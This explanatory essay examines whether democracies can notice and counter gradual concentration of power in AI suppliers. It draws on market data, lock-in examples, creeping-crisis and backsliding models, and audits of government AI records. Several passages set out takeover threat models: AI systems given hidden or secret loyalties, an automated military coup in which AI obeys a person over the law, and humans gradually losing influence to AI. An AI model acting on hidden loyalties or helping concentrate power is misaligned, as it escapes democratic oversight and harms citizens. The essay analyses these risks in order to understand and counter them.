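# Whether democracies can notice and act on a gradual concentration of power in AI suppliers

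## What it means for power to concentrate gradually in AI suppliers

An AI supplier is a company that provides AI models, or the chips and cloud computing they run on, to governments, firms or the public. Power concentrates gradually in AI suppliers when a few of them gain more ability to decide matters of public importance through many small, mostly lawful steps, such as a tax office's software contract, a merger, or a ministry's decision to stop training its own analysts. No single step looks like a seizure of power. The question for a democracy is whether its institutions could notice the change as it happens and act in time.

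Economists have long studied market concentration, and political scientists the influence of large firms, but research on AI's part in either is much newer. Work on extreme concentration of power is recent and small in scale. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations trying to reduce the risk, and one public grant programme, worth $4 million, as of September 2025. Most of that work consists of arguments and scenarios, which are less firm than the market data.

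### The suppliers, layer by layer

AI supply has four layers. The bottom layer is chips, which some companies design and others manufacture. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use that computing power to train and run AI models. Applications are the products people use directly, such as a chatbot, a search engine or a case-handling system in a benefits office, and they rely on these models.

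Concentration is greatest at the bottom of the AI supply chain, in chips. Nvidia, the American chip designer, took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Its share of the computing power supplied is smaller, at about three-fifths in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), which suggests that Nvidia earns more per unit of computing than its rivals do. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. It held a record 72.5% of the market for foundries, the factories that make other firms' designs, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Stead and Hobbs put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90%.

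Nvidia's hold may be loosening. Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reports a calculation by JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest that Nvidia accounts for only 39% of the computing that leading AI developers have contracted to buy. That figure covers future contracts and a handful of buyers, so it is not directly comparable with a share of current sales. Google and Amazon, which are among Nvidia's challengers in chips, are also two of the three largest cloud companies, so less concentration in chip design could leave the same companies controlling more of the whole stack.

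Cloud computing has more competitors than the foundry market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's figures for worldwide shares in the third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Alibaba and Oracle 4% each, and many smaller firms with 3% or less. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The cloud market scores roughly 1,350, about the same as seven equal firms. In the foundry market, TSMC's share alone adds more than 5,200 to the index.

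The cloud figures also show that reliance on suppliers can grow while their market share stays stable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their 2026 shares again add up to 61%. Over those three years, quarterly spending on the whole market rose from $68 billion to $168 billion, so customers now pay the three companies about two and a half times as much.

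Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes most of OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and most of Anthropic's to Amazon and Google. AI suppliers are therefore customers of other AI suppliers, and a ministry that chose OpenAI to avoid Microsoft could still have its work run on Microsoft's machines.

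Model developers are in close competition. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability for the last couple of years, and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. No developer dominates the use of AI computing either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Buyers can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker, though many buyers would still need one of the same clouds to run them.

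Suppliers are hardest to count at the application layer. Two products from different vendors may run on the same model in the same data centre, so an office with five applications can have one supplier. Some applications reach people who never chose an AI product, because Google and Meta build AI into search results, advertising and the ranking of posts. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, describes how a small number of large firms provide much of the cloud infrastructure, model access and tools that American public agencies, researchers and smaller firms use.

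### From market share to political power

A supplier's market share, its users' dependence on it and its power can each exist without the others. A particular user depends on a supplier if it cannot replace that supplier within a tolerable time and at a tolerable cost. Power, in the definition that Stead and Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber, is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. A supplier with half the market has little hold over customers who can leave in a week. A tiny firm with almost no market share can have a great deal of hold over a country's pensions ministry if it wrote the only software able to read the country's pension records.

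An invented example shows how a government agency can gradually come to depend on an AI supplier. A benefits agency that wants help answering letters picks the AI service of a large cloud company, partly because its files are already there. For the first few months, it could drop the service without much trouble. Then engineers write programs to fit the supplier's interface, caseworkers learn the supplier's tools, and a contractor adapts the model to benefits law. Meanwhile, the agency stops hiring people who can answer the letters unaided. According to Tran, an essential service leaving a cloud provider at that point may have to rewrite applications, move large data sets, replace the identity and monitoring services, rebuild whatever it had fine-tuned, and retrain staff. These technical, contractual and staffing obstacles are usually called lock-in.

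The supplier now has bargaining power. If leaving would cost the agency €50 million, the supplier can add nearly that much to the bill before leaving becomes the cheaper choice. Companies already do something like this to one another. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who heard TSMC being increasingly explicit, in its October earnings call, in asserting the bargaining power it gets from its manufacturing lead.

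A supplier's power to raise prices is commercial, but it becomes political when the supplier wants a public decision, such as approval for a merger, a weaker liability rule or a permit for a data centre. Ministers who would otherwise refuse must then consider what would happen to benefit payments if relations with the supplier worsened, and they may do so even if the supplier never raises the subject. The supplier's earnings also pay for lobbying. Once officials use its models to summarise evidence and draft options, the supplier has some influence over what ministers read about it. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case, in which a company controls indispensable infrastructure and uses it to dictate terms and resist governance.

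None of these steps is automatic. The agency might keep a second supplier ready. Governments write the law, buy in bulk and can put heavy pressure on a company, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Concentration figures are best treated as a reason to check whether buyers depend on a supplier and, if they do, whether that dependence gives the supplier influence.

### How this differs from a coup

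Stead and Hobbs group the routes to extreme concentration of power by speed. A company or country can build up a lead in AI gradually, with each gain making the next one easier. It can also pull ahead rapidly if AI begins to improve AI. Or someone can take control suddenly by hacking AI systems, giving them hidden loyalties or seizing them by force.

80,000 Hours describes a more sudden route, an automated military coup, in which an official commands military AI systems trained to obey a person rather than the law, or a company plants a secret loyalty that later generations of the systems inherit. Such a coup would need few human accomplices, which removes the safeguard of soldiers refusing orders. But it would still happen at a definite time and have an identifiable culprit, and democracies already have some ways to respond to a coup through their constitutions, courts and press.

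A sequence of lawful contracts gives democracies no clear event to react to. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, described to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi what the result might look like in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue and nobody loses the vote. Small groups within the parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, and those candidates approve of what the companies are doing. Voters, who no longer have jobs, pick whoever offers the best handouts. A small group decides foreign policy and investment outside the electoral process.

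Gradual and deliberate concentration of power can't be cleanly separated, and Hadshar doubts that they will occur separately in practice. She thinks powerful people will most likely pursue concentration on purpose, because they already act strategically today. 80,000 Hours adds that a power grab might come last, after power has concentrated by other means. In that case, slowly growing dependence on AI suppliers could make it easier to seize power later.

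### Why some researchers count it among catastrophic risks

The case for treating this as a catastrophe, and not merely as a bad market, rests on three dynamics that both Hadshar and 80,000 Hours describe. The first is power grabs. The second is economic. If AI does most of the work, income moves from workers to the owners of the AI systems, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less incentive to look after its citizens. The third is damage to people's ability to understand events, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference and considers the least studied of the three. It could come from corporate secrecy, change too fast for people to follow, AI advisers biased towards their makers, or persuasion campaigns aimed at individual legislators. The three dynamics reinforce one another because wealth buys political influence, which helps protect that wealth, and citizens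 who don't understand what is happening are less likely to resist.

The profile's illustrative story runs from 2029 to 2035. A fictional company, Apex AI, wins three of nine seats on a council that directs American AI development. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict collapse if the merger fails. When citizens ask their AI assistants, which the same two companies make, they are told that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails, and by the end of the story the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

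Permanence would make this worse than earlier tyrannies. Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need workers and soldiers, and in this scenario rulers would need neither. An AI system could also keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator dies.

How far power could concentrate depends largely on how capable AI becomes. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped at the level it had reached in December 2025, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration, but would still be concerned about a moderate kind within the historical range. Forecasts of AI's capabilities are uncertain. AI researchers in a survey cited by 80,000 Hours gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116, although the two questions sound nearly alike.

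*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a similar worry, but about humans in general losing influence, possibly to AI systems that nobody controls, even if no company seeks power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers to function. AI could remove that need even if people kept the vote. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can listen less to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Politicians would still hold office, but would look to AI systems for advice on what to legislate, how to draft it and what existing law means.

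Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice that humans were gradually losing influence and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", mainly because stopping it would be hard when each system that might protect another is under pressure too. A state could protect workers against replacement, but the companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and then grow wealthier. Kulveit and colleagues put less emphasis on noticing, but they point out that human influence could shrink during a boom, with output rising and public services improving, so the indicators that people usually watch would look good.

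Cotra argues that society could come to depend on one company's AI for protection. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, software developers already need AI to find and patch flaws as fast as other people's AI discovers them. Auditors may need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, and armies may need it to face AI-run armies. While several companies offer equally good systems, a customer can use one to guard against another. But if AI accelerates AI research, a gap that hardly matters now could become too large for any competitor's system to defend against the leading one. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lag would equal thirty months of current progress. "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", Cotra writes, referring to Anthropic's model. Police and armed forces would then depend on a single company, whose leaders might have trained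 the system to obey them.

This is the most extreme form of dependence, because the user cannot check the supplier without the supplier's help. It would arise only with a sharp acceleration, and the leading developers have so far stayed close together, which is a reason not to assume that one will pull far ahead. Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, and should train models to obey the law rather than the company. Both rules would need a third party competent enough to verify compliance.

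### The reply that most people would resist

Almost everybody would lose from extreme concentration, including most of the people who are powerful now, such as legislators, generals, owners of businesses outside AI, and executives of the AI companies that fell behind. They have money, votes and legal authority, and people with power seldom hand it over. This is a serious objection, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the reasons that power might stay distributed by default, along with the possibilities that AI proves less transformative than expected and that ordinary regulation is enough.

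But according to the profile, such people will defend their position only "if they are able to tell what's going on". Epistemic interference attacks that ability, and it can matter without fooling the whole public. Hadshar thinks narrower groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, may be the more important check, and asks how they will get and sort their information in ten or twenty years. She expects there will be so much material that they will have to use AI filters, whether or not they trust the filters.

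A second condition is that people who notice the concentration of power must still be able to act on it. An agency head may see that the government relies too heavily on one company. But leaving would hurt that agency this year, while the benefit would be spread over the whole country for decades, so the sensible decision for each agency is to stay. Hadshar is sceptical that realising how bad things are will make people "suddenly start being sensible", because it has not usually done so before. Resistance can also backfire, since stronger government control over AI companies might reduce the chance of a corporate power grab but make one by government officials easier.

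AI tools might also help large numbers of people coordinate faster than ever before, as Hadshar acknowledges, and rival suppliers have the motive and technical knowledge to expose the leading supplier's conduct. The theory doesn't determine whether these effects outweigh the ones that concentrate power. They could be enough to check that power in a society that can tell what is happening and still has the means to respond, so the outcome depends on the society's institutions.

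### What it takes to change course

In a review of 72 works about digital sovereignty, organisational learning and technology governance, Tran proposes five conditions under which institutions can revise a commitment to a technology. They must recognise and retain the relevant knowledge, pass it on to other institutions, protect people who use it to challenge a decision, authorise a correction, and preserve a feasible alternative. Tran presents these as theoretical propositions and has not tested them against outcomes. They are useful because an investigator could look for evidence of each one.

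Two hypothetical hospitals show why the last two conditions are separate. In the first, a committee has the authority to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. This hospital lacks what Tran calls retained option value, the practical alternatives still available after a commitment to a technology. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan or staff who still know the old procedure would be good evidence of it. A list of other vendors or a contract clause allowing termination is weaker evidence. In the second hospital, changing supplier would be technically easy, but nobody has a duty to consider complaints about the system. This hospital lacks what Tran calls authoritative corrigibility, a working route from a substantiated challenge to someone who must answer it and can change practice.

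For a democracy that relies on AI suppliers, the five conditions become a chain of six links. Knowledge requires monitoring capacity, which is an institution's ability to collect, keep and compare records that would show dependence growing. The most direct tool would be a dependency register, a central record of which public services rely on which suppliers, including suppliers whose AI is built into other products. Governments' current records are incomplete. Knowledge also requires legislators who can interpret the records.

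Oversight bodies are largely responsible for passing knowledge on and challenging decisions. These are public institutions that examine the government or companies, such as audit offices, inspectors general and competition authorities. They need the freedom to report what they find, and they need structural independence, which means not depending on those they examine for appointments, budgets, information, careers or tools. Independence is a separate link because an AI supplier can be the subject of an inquiry, the inspector's next employer and the maker of the inspector's software at the same time. Where independence fails, an industry can steer its regulator towards serving the industry's interests, which is known as regulatory capture. Authorising correction requires a path from a warning to a law or an enforcement decision, and preserving alternatives requires a practical way to leave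 a supplier.

The links work in series, so strength in one does little to make up for weakness in another. If each of the six independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only about a quarter of the time. The 80% is invented and the independence is doubtful, since a scandal can strengthen several links at once and a dominant supplier can weaken them. Even so, the arithmetic suggests how a country with respectable institutions at every stage might fail to respond. Delay makes responding harder because lock-in tends to deepen with use. A warning that an agency could easily have acted on in its third year with a supplier may arrive in the tenth, when nobody on the staff remembers how the work was done before.

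## Why slow change can go unnoticed

An institution needs four things to detect a change: a baseline, a current measurement to compare with it, a threshold above which the difference calls for a response, and someone whose job is to look. A river authority has all four if an engineer must read a gauge every morning, compare the reading with the usual level for the season, and warn the towns downstream when the water is a metre above that level.

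That arrangement works well for floods, but a slow trend can make every part of it fail. If people update the baseline each year, it rises along with the trend. There may be no measurements, because few offices collect figures on a problem that has not yet hurt anyone. Each year's change can be too small to reach the threshold. And an official's duty to look often begins with an event, such as an accident or a complaint, but a slow trend may not produce one. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, observe that almost every European bureaucracy now has a crisis room and a formal approach to risk. They place slow-building crises in the gap between the two. A crisis team waits for an emergency, and a risk register covers hazards that somebody has already listed.

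### An invented example

Suppose one supplier does 20% of a government's AI work and its share rises by 4 percentage points a year. The procurement office checks the share annually and opens an inquiry if it has risen by more than 5 points since the previous check. After ten years the supplier does 60% of the work and the office has never opened an inquiry, although every reviewer measured the share correctly and followed the rule.

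A different rule requires an inquiry once the supplier's share in any year is 15 points above its starting level. The share is 32% in year three, up 12 points, and 36% in year four, up 16 points, so the inquiry opens in year four.

This rule also causes more false alarms. Suppose another supplier starts at 20%, but its share rises or falls by 3 points each year as if by coin toss, so it has no upward trend. The yearly rule never triggers an inquiry, because no single change exceeds 5 points. The 15-point rule triggers one if the rises ever outnumber the falls by five, which has about an 11% chance of happening within ten years. If ten departments each applied the rule to a different, unrelated supplier of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm in the decade would be nearly 70%. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detects the real trend later.

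| Rule for opening an inquiry | When it catches the steady rise | Share by then | Chance of a false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 points up in one year | Never | – | 0% |
| 15 points above the starting level | Year 4 | 36% | 11% |
| 25 points above the starting level | Year 7 | 48% | 0.2% |

The rule can also open an inquiry into a rise that is real but harmless, since it measures market share and not dependence.

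False alarms waste time and can make people distrust later warnings. In a model of media and elections by Li, Raiha and Shotts (2022), voters who expect an outlet to cry wolf ignore its warnings, including the correct ones. Extreme caution can also make warnings less credible, according to a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo that Steimer (2026) describes in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*. A responsible watchdog that waits for strong evidence seldom issues a warning, so any warning the public hears is more likely to come from a watchdog that simply wants to harm the politician, and people discount it. Both models concern politicians, but an audit office that warned about a popular AI supplier could face the same suspicion.

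### Creeping crises

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or essential systems that develops over time and across places, gives early signs, receives varying amounts of attention and never gets an adequate response. They distinguish a threat's potential for damage from the attention it receives. An explosion raises both at once. In a creeping crisis, the potential for damage can grow for years while attention stays low or comes and goes. In one of their examples, which is close to AI supply, companies and governments gradually accumulate personal data while the public sees separate leaks, hacks and spying scandals.

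Dealing with a symptom can prolong the underlying problem, because people then stop paying attention. Suppose a cloud outage halts benefit payments for a day, and the ministry responds by buying a better service guarantee from the same supplier. The complaints stop, but the ministry is as dependent as before. Politicians also have reasons to ignore a long-running problem. If they acknowledge it, people may ask why they did nothing earlier, and they may have no solution to offer. Boin and colleagues add that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it, because many people rely on the conditions that produce it, such as cheap antibiotics or big data. AI services that save an agency money every month would be another such condition.

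The article offers a definition and a research agenda but tests neither. Its main cases, including AIDS and Covid-19, all became full crises, so we can't learn from them how many slow trends looked equally worrying and then faded. A government would need to know that to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Baselines that move with the trend

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people's sense of what is normal changes by studying what they post about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, they analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts containing weather words and compared the temperature with that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some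 counties had already had years of unusual temperatures and others had not, so the researchers could estimate how past exposure affected how much people posted about the weather. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

When cold weather was colder than usual, people commented on it more at first, but not in counties where this had happened for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat in humid places stopped drawing extra comment even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The results suggest that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. People still minded the unusual weather after five to ten years of exposure, and their posts on other subjects were still more negative during it. Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline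 to high-emissions climate projections and found that about a quarter of the years in this century would seem cooler than expected, despite large warming.

In the invented example, an official who joins in year five, when the supplier has 40% of the work, may take that share as normal. A formal review can also miss the change if it compares each year's share with the average of the previous three years, because the difference is 8 points in year three and still the same in year ten.

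The analogy with weather has limits. Twitter users rely on memory, but an official can look up old contracts if somebody kept them. The study also covers only average temperatures, and the researchers expect people to get used to storms, floods and wildfires more slowly. People might likewise still find an AI supplier's sudden outage remarkable after they have got used to a steady rise in its share.

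### Attention that comes in bursts

Legislatures and ministries face more problems than they can consider at once. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that policymakers cope by tying decisions to one or a few indicators and neglecting the rest, a habit they call indicator lock. As the neglected indicators change, policy fits actual conditions less and less. Eventually the gap becomes impossible to ignore, and a large correction follows.

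If governments weighed many indicators fairly evenly, the sizes of their policy changes would follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this with 10,000 random values for each of five indicators. They measured kurtosis, which rises when a distribution has more extreme values. With equal weights it was 2.94, close to the bell curve's 3.0. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, it rose to 5.65. Changes in American federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 also depart from the bell curve in this way. In most years a typical programme's budget hardly changed, but occasionally one changed enormously.

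Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found similar patterns in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They used a version of kurtosis on which a bell curve scores about 0.12. Stories in the New York Times scored 0.28, hearings in the House of Representatives 0.33 and total American federal spending 0.54. Central government spending in Denmark scored 0.43. They attribute the differences to friction, because an editor can change the subject in a day but a budget needs the agreement of many people. However, scores did not always rise with friction, since American statutes scored only 0.25, below the newspaper.

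Baumgartner and colleagues describe how a worsening problem may get no response, and perhaps no systematic tracking, until it passes some threshold and the government rushes to catch up. With AI suppliers, the years without a response would be those when leaving a supplier is cheapest. A rushed response could also do harm, for example if a minister ordered every agency to stop using a service before its replacement worked. But their statistics pool all areas of policy, so they show that governments respond unevenly, not whether they take longer to respond to slow problems than to fast ones.

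### Acting before the effects are clear

Waiting for a clear signal also makes it harder to act, a problem the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In the invented example, an inquiry in year one could easily redirect the supplier's 24% of the work but would have little evidence of harm, while one in year ten might have plenty of evidence but would have 60% of the work to move.

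The dilemma doesn't imply that governments should always act early, since one that paid for a second supplier in the first year might never need it. Collingridge favoured decisions that remain easy to correct, which limit the harm from acting unnecessarily or waiting too long.

### Small steps that people accept

Research on elected leaders who gradually dismantle democracy suggests that even when people notice each step, they may let it pass. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) draws on sixteen cases and argues that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019) models mathematically how small steps can lead to catastrophe without timely resistance. A later review, *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), sets out a compact version.

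The players are an incumbent leader, the electorate and a series of challengers. Policies lie on a line, with the voters' favourite at 0 and the incumbent's somewhere between 0 and 1. Each period's challenger shares the voters' favourite with some probability, and otherwise favours −1, which is further from the voters than the incumbent is. The voters' loss is the square of the distance between their favourite policy and the one they get. They value democracy only for the better policies it may bring them.

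In each period the incumbent chooses whether to tilt the system, for instance by changing the electoral rules, and the voters choose whether to keep supporting the incumbent. Tilting raises φ, the probability that the incumbent stays in office after losing the voters' support. This probability starts at zero and never falls.

If the incumbent's position is 0.5 and the challenger's is −1, voters lose 0.25 in that period by keeping the incumbent and 1 by replacing the incumbent. Tolerating the tilt therefore leaves them 0.75 better off now, but it makes them less able to remove the incumbent later, when a better challenger may be available.

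Democracy fails in this model under either of two conditions. If voters much prefer the incumbent to the likely alternatives, they knowingly let φ rise because they care little about being able to choose someone else. If they oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is, the incumbent can stay in office only by tilting the system, and does so. According to Luo and Przeworski, democracy is safe from this process when voters find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

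The case of the popular incumbent applies well to AI suppliers. When an agency adopts a useful feature that works only with one supplier's systems, it raises the probability that the government would have to keep that supplier even after it wanted to switch. The agency may do so knowingly because the product is better than its rivals and the agency doesn't expect to leave. The supplier doesn't need a plan to take power, since the buyer faces the same trade-off whether the supplier wants control or just more sales.

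Other assumptions fit AI suppliers less well. Grillo and colleagues note that all the theories they review treat backsliding as the work of goal-oriented actors. In the model, voters can protect democracy by threatening to remove the incumbent, who foresees the punishment and holds back. That threat would not stop lock-in that grows from an agency's own habits, such as no longer training analysts. The model also has a single electorate that bears the whole loss, whereas a government has many agencies that each consider mainly their own losses. The case of the unpopular incumbent assumes a deliberate effort to become irremovable, although a supplier losing customers would have a commercial motive to make leaving harder.

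Another model in the review, by Howell and colleagues, is closer to a moving baseline. An overseer such as a legislature lets the executive's authority grow because it might want the executive to have that authority in an emergency. If the overseer later refuses a further extension, the executive still keeps the authority it already has, so each extension makes later refusals less effective as a limit. Similarly, a ministry that would never have given one supplier 60% of its casework at the outset might agree to raise the supplier's share from 50% to 60%, because refusing would still leave the supplier with half.

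### Attention to AI and attention to dependence

AI is a poor example of a hidden threat because it is constantly in the news. Visibility alone did not bring a timely response to Covid-19, which Boin and colleagues describe as arriving in full view and still surprising politicians and hospital administrators. But the theory of creeping crises depends on a lack of attention, so AI's prominence remains a serious objection to applying the theory here.

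However, people can follow AI closely without following who depends on whom. Readers of a story about a new model or lost jobs don't learn how many benefits offices could replace their supplier within a month. Even people who follow the industry's figures could miss the change, because the largest cloud companies' combined market share has stayed flat while their customers' spending has grown. It would be a case of indicator lock if legislators judged AI by the capability of the newest model and so missed the change too.

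General interest in AI might still help. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that policymakers who are already attending to one problem can find it easier to take up a related one, so a parliament with an AI committee may need little persuasion to ask about suppliers. But they also argue that intense concern with one set of issues can make it harder to raise others. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing the number of parliamentary questions that mention AI at all with the number that ask how long a public service would need to change supplier. If the two rose together, that would suggest that general interest mostly helps.

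Outages and price disputes will draw attention to dependence on AI suppliers. But price disputes are likely to come late, because a supplier has little to gain from demanding higher prices from a customer who can still leave easily.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A government could choose the measure, the baseline, the threshold for action and the official responsible before it knows whom the results will embarrass. For example, a law could require the audit office to publish each year every supplier's share of public spending on AI and the number of essential services that could not replace their supplier within six months. The office would compare these figures with those from a fixed starting year and open an inquiry if any passed a limit set in the law.

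Officials could not then quietly move the baseline, and the comparison would happen even in a year when ministers were busy with a war or a recession. The rule might also reduce the suspicion that Gulotty and Luo describe. If the law sets when a warning is due, a supplier will find it harder to dismiss it as an auditor's grudge.

A legal threshold can force somebody to report, but it can't guarantee a political response. Baumgartner and colleagues find it impossible to link a given level of a social problem to a given level of government action, because the level that prompts a response depends on which party governs and what else is on the agenda. A threshold can also create its own indicator lock if agencies stay below the limit by buying the same AI through several resellers. More indicators would make that harder but would cause more false alarms. Whoever sets the limit at the start also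 faces the Collingridge dilemma, with little evidence for choosing 15 points over 25.

These problems are easier to tolerate if crossing the threshold triggers only a modest response, such as an inquiry that requires each essential service to test moving a small part of its work to another supplier. Even after a false alarm, the government would learn how long a real move would take. It could accept several unnecessary tests in a decade, but would need much stronger evidence before cancelling a contract.

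## What governments know about their own dependence

A government can apply a legal threshold for dependence only if it can measure how much its services rely on each supplier. Audits in the United States and the Netherlands suggest that neither government could measure this from its own records. Both governments keep relevant records, but they created them for other purposes, such as informing the public or controlling costs.

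| Record | Who fills it in | Who mainly reads it | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | The agency that uses the system | Central government, auditors, the public | How hard the system would be to replace |
| Contract data | Procurement officers | Finance departments, auditors | Models and clouds that the vendor buys from other companies |
| Risk assessment | The ministry that buys the service | Its own managers | Risks that arise when many ministries share a supplier |
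| Company accounts | The supplier | Investors | Which customers could not leave |

### AI inventories

An executive order of December 2020 told most American federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Each agency writes its own list, and the early ones were poor. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, covered 23 civilian agencies. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 had given complete information about every use, while the other 15 had left gaps or made mistakes. Some omitted whether a system was planned or already running, which matters here because an agency can depend only on a running system. Two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

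Some agencies took much longer to publish an inventory. The Small Business Administration (SBA) released its first only in March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SBA officials could not determine why earlier inventories were never published, and cited missing documents and turnover among the staff responsible.

Unlike most agencies, the Defense Department does not have to publish an AI inventory. It has a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, which auditors consulted for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The secrecy has an obvious military justification, but any count based on the public inventories will omit a department that signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in July 2025.

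The Dutch government has a public Algorithm Register. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 70 government organisations that said they were using or had used 433 AI systems. Only 5% of the systems were in the register. Of the 433, 167 were still experimental and 141 were no longer in use, which makes the gap less alarming. But the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of their systems, and for 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations.

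The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Under the EU's AI law, high-risk systems must meet extra conditions, so the officials who fill in the form can avoid work by choosing the lower category. An agency could have a similar reason to understate its dependence if a high figure led to an inquiry.

Even a complete and accurate inventory would be a poor measure of dependence, because it counts uses. A chatbot that 50,000 caseworkers rely on every day is one entry, and so is a trial with five users. American agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, but the increase could reflect a large change in how the government works or many small pilots.

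### Contracts and what buyers remember

For its 2026 report on acquisitions, GAO went beyond the inventories and examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the cases for variety, not at random, so the results can't show how common a problem is across the government.

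To find the cases, the auditors began with public inventories and news reports, then had to ask officials whether each use of AI involved a contract. One of the 13 acquisitions was not in any public inventory, and the auditors learned of it from the agency's leaders.

None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because none of their policies required it. The Department of Veterans Affairs had paid for software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the software in January 2023 because the benefit over existing tools did not justify the cost. The department did not record what it had learned, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types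 of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record, and the agency later extended its use of that vendor by 12 months.

GAO was examining how well agencies buy AI, so these findings bear on dependence only indirectly. They matter because dependence grows through renewals. An official deciding whether to renew a contract needs to know how the product has performed and what the alternatives were like. If the agency hasn't kept that information, the vendor may be the only party with it.

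The same cases also contain evidence that agencies do not always get stuck with what they buy. By February 2026 they had retired three of the 13 systems, including the damage model. The Army turned down an AI system for its combat vehicles when the proposed licence came to about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army saw that price before it had committed. Officials on another Army project told the auditors that government buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the cost of the computing needed to run it.

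Contract data can also miss AI. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor later added a chatbot the agency had never requested. In such cases, the contract may have no terms about AI. Contract terms can matter as much as price. FEMA could not share its damage model's results with state governments because it had not obtained the necessary data rights.

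In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to include terms on vendor lock-in in AI contracts and to share what they learn through a central repository. GAO recommended that four agencies collect lessons for the repository, and all four have agreed. These lessons should help officials write better contracts, but they would not provide a full record of which services rely on which suppliers.

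### Risk assessments

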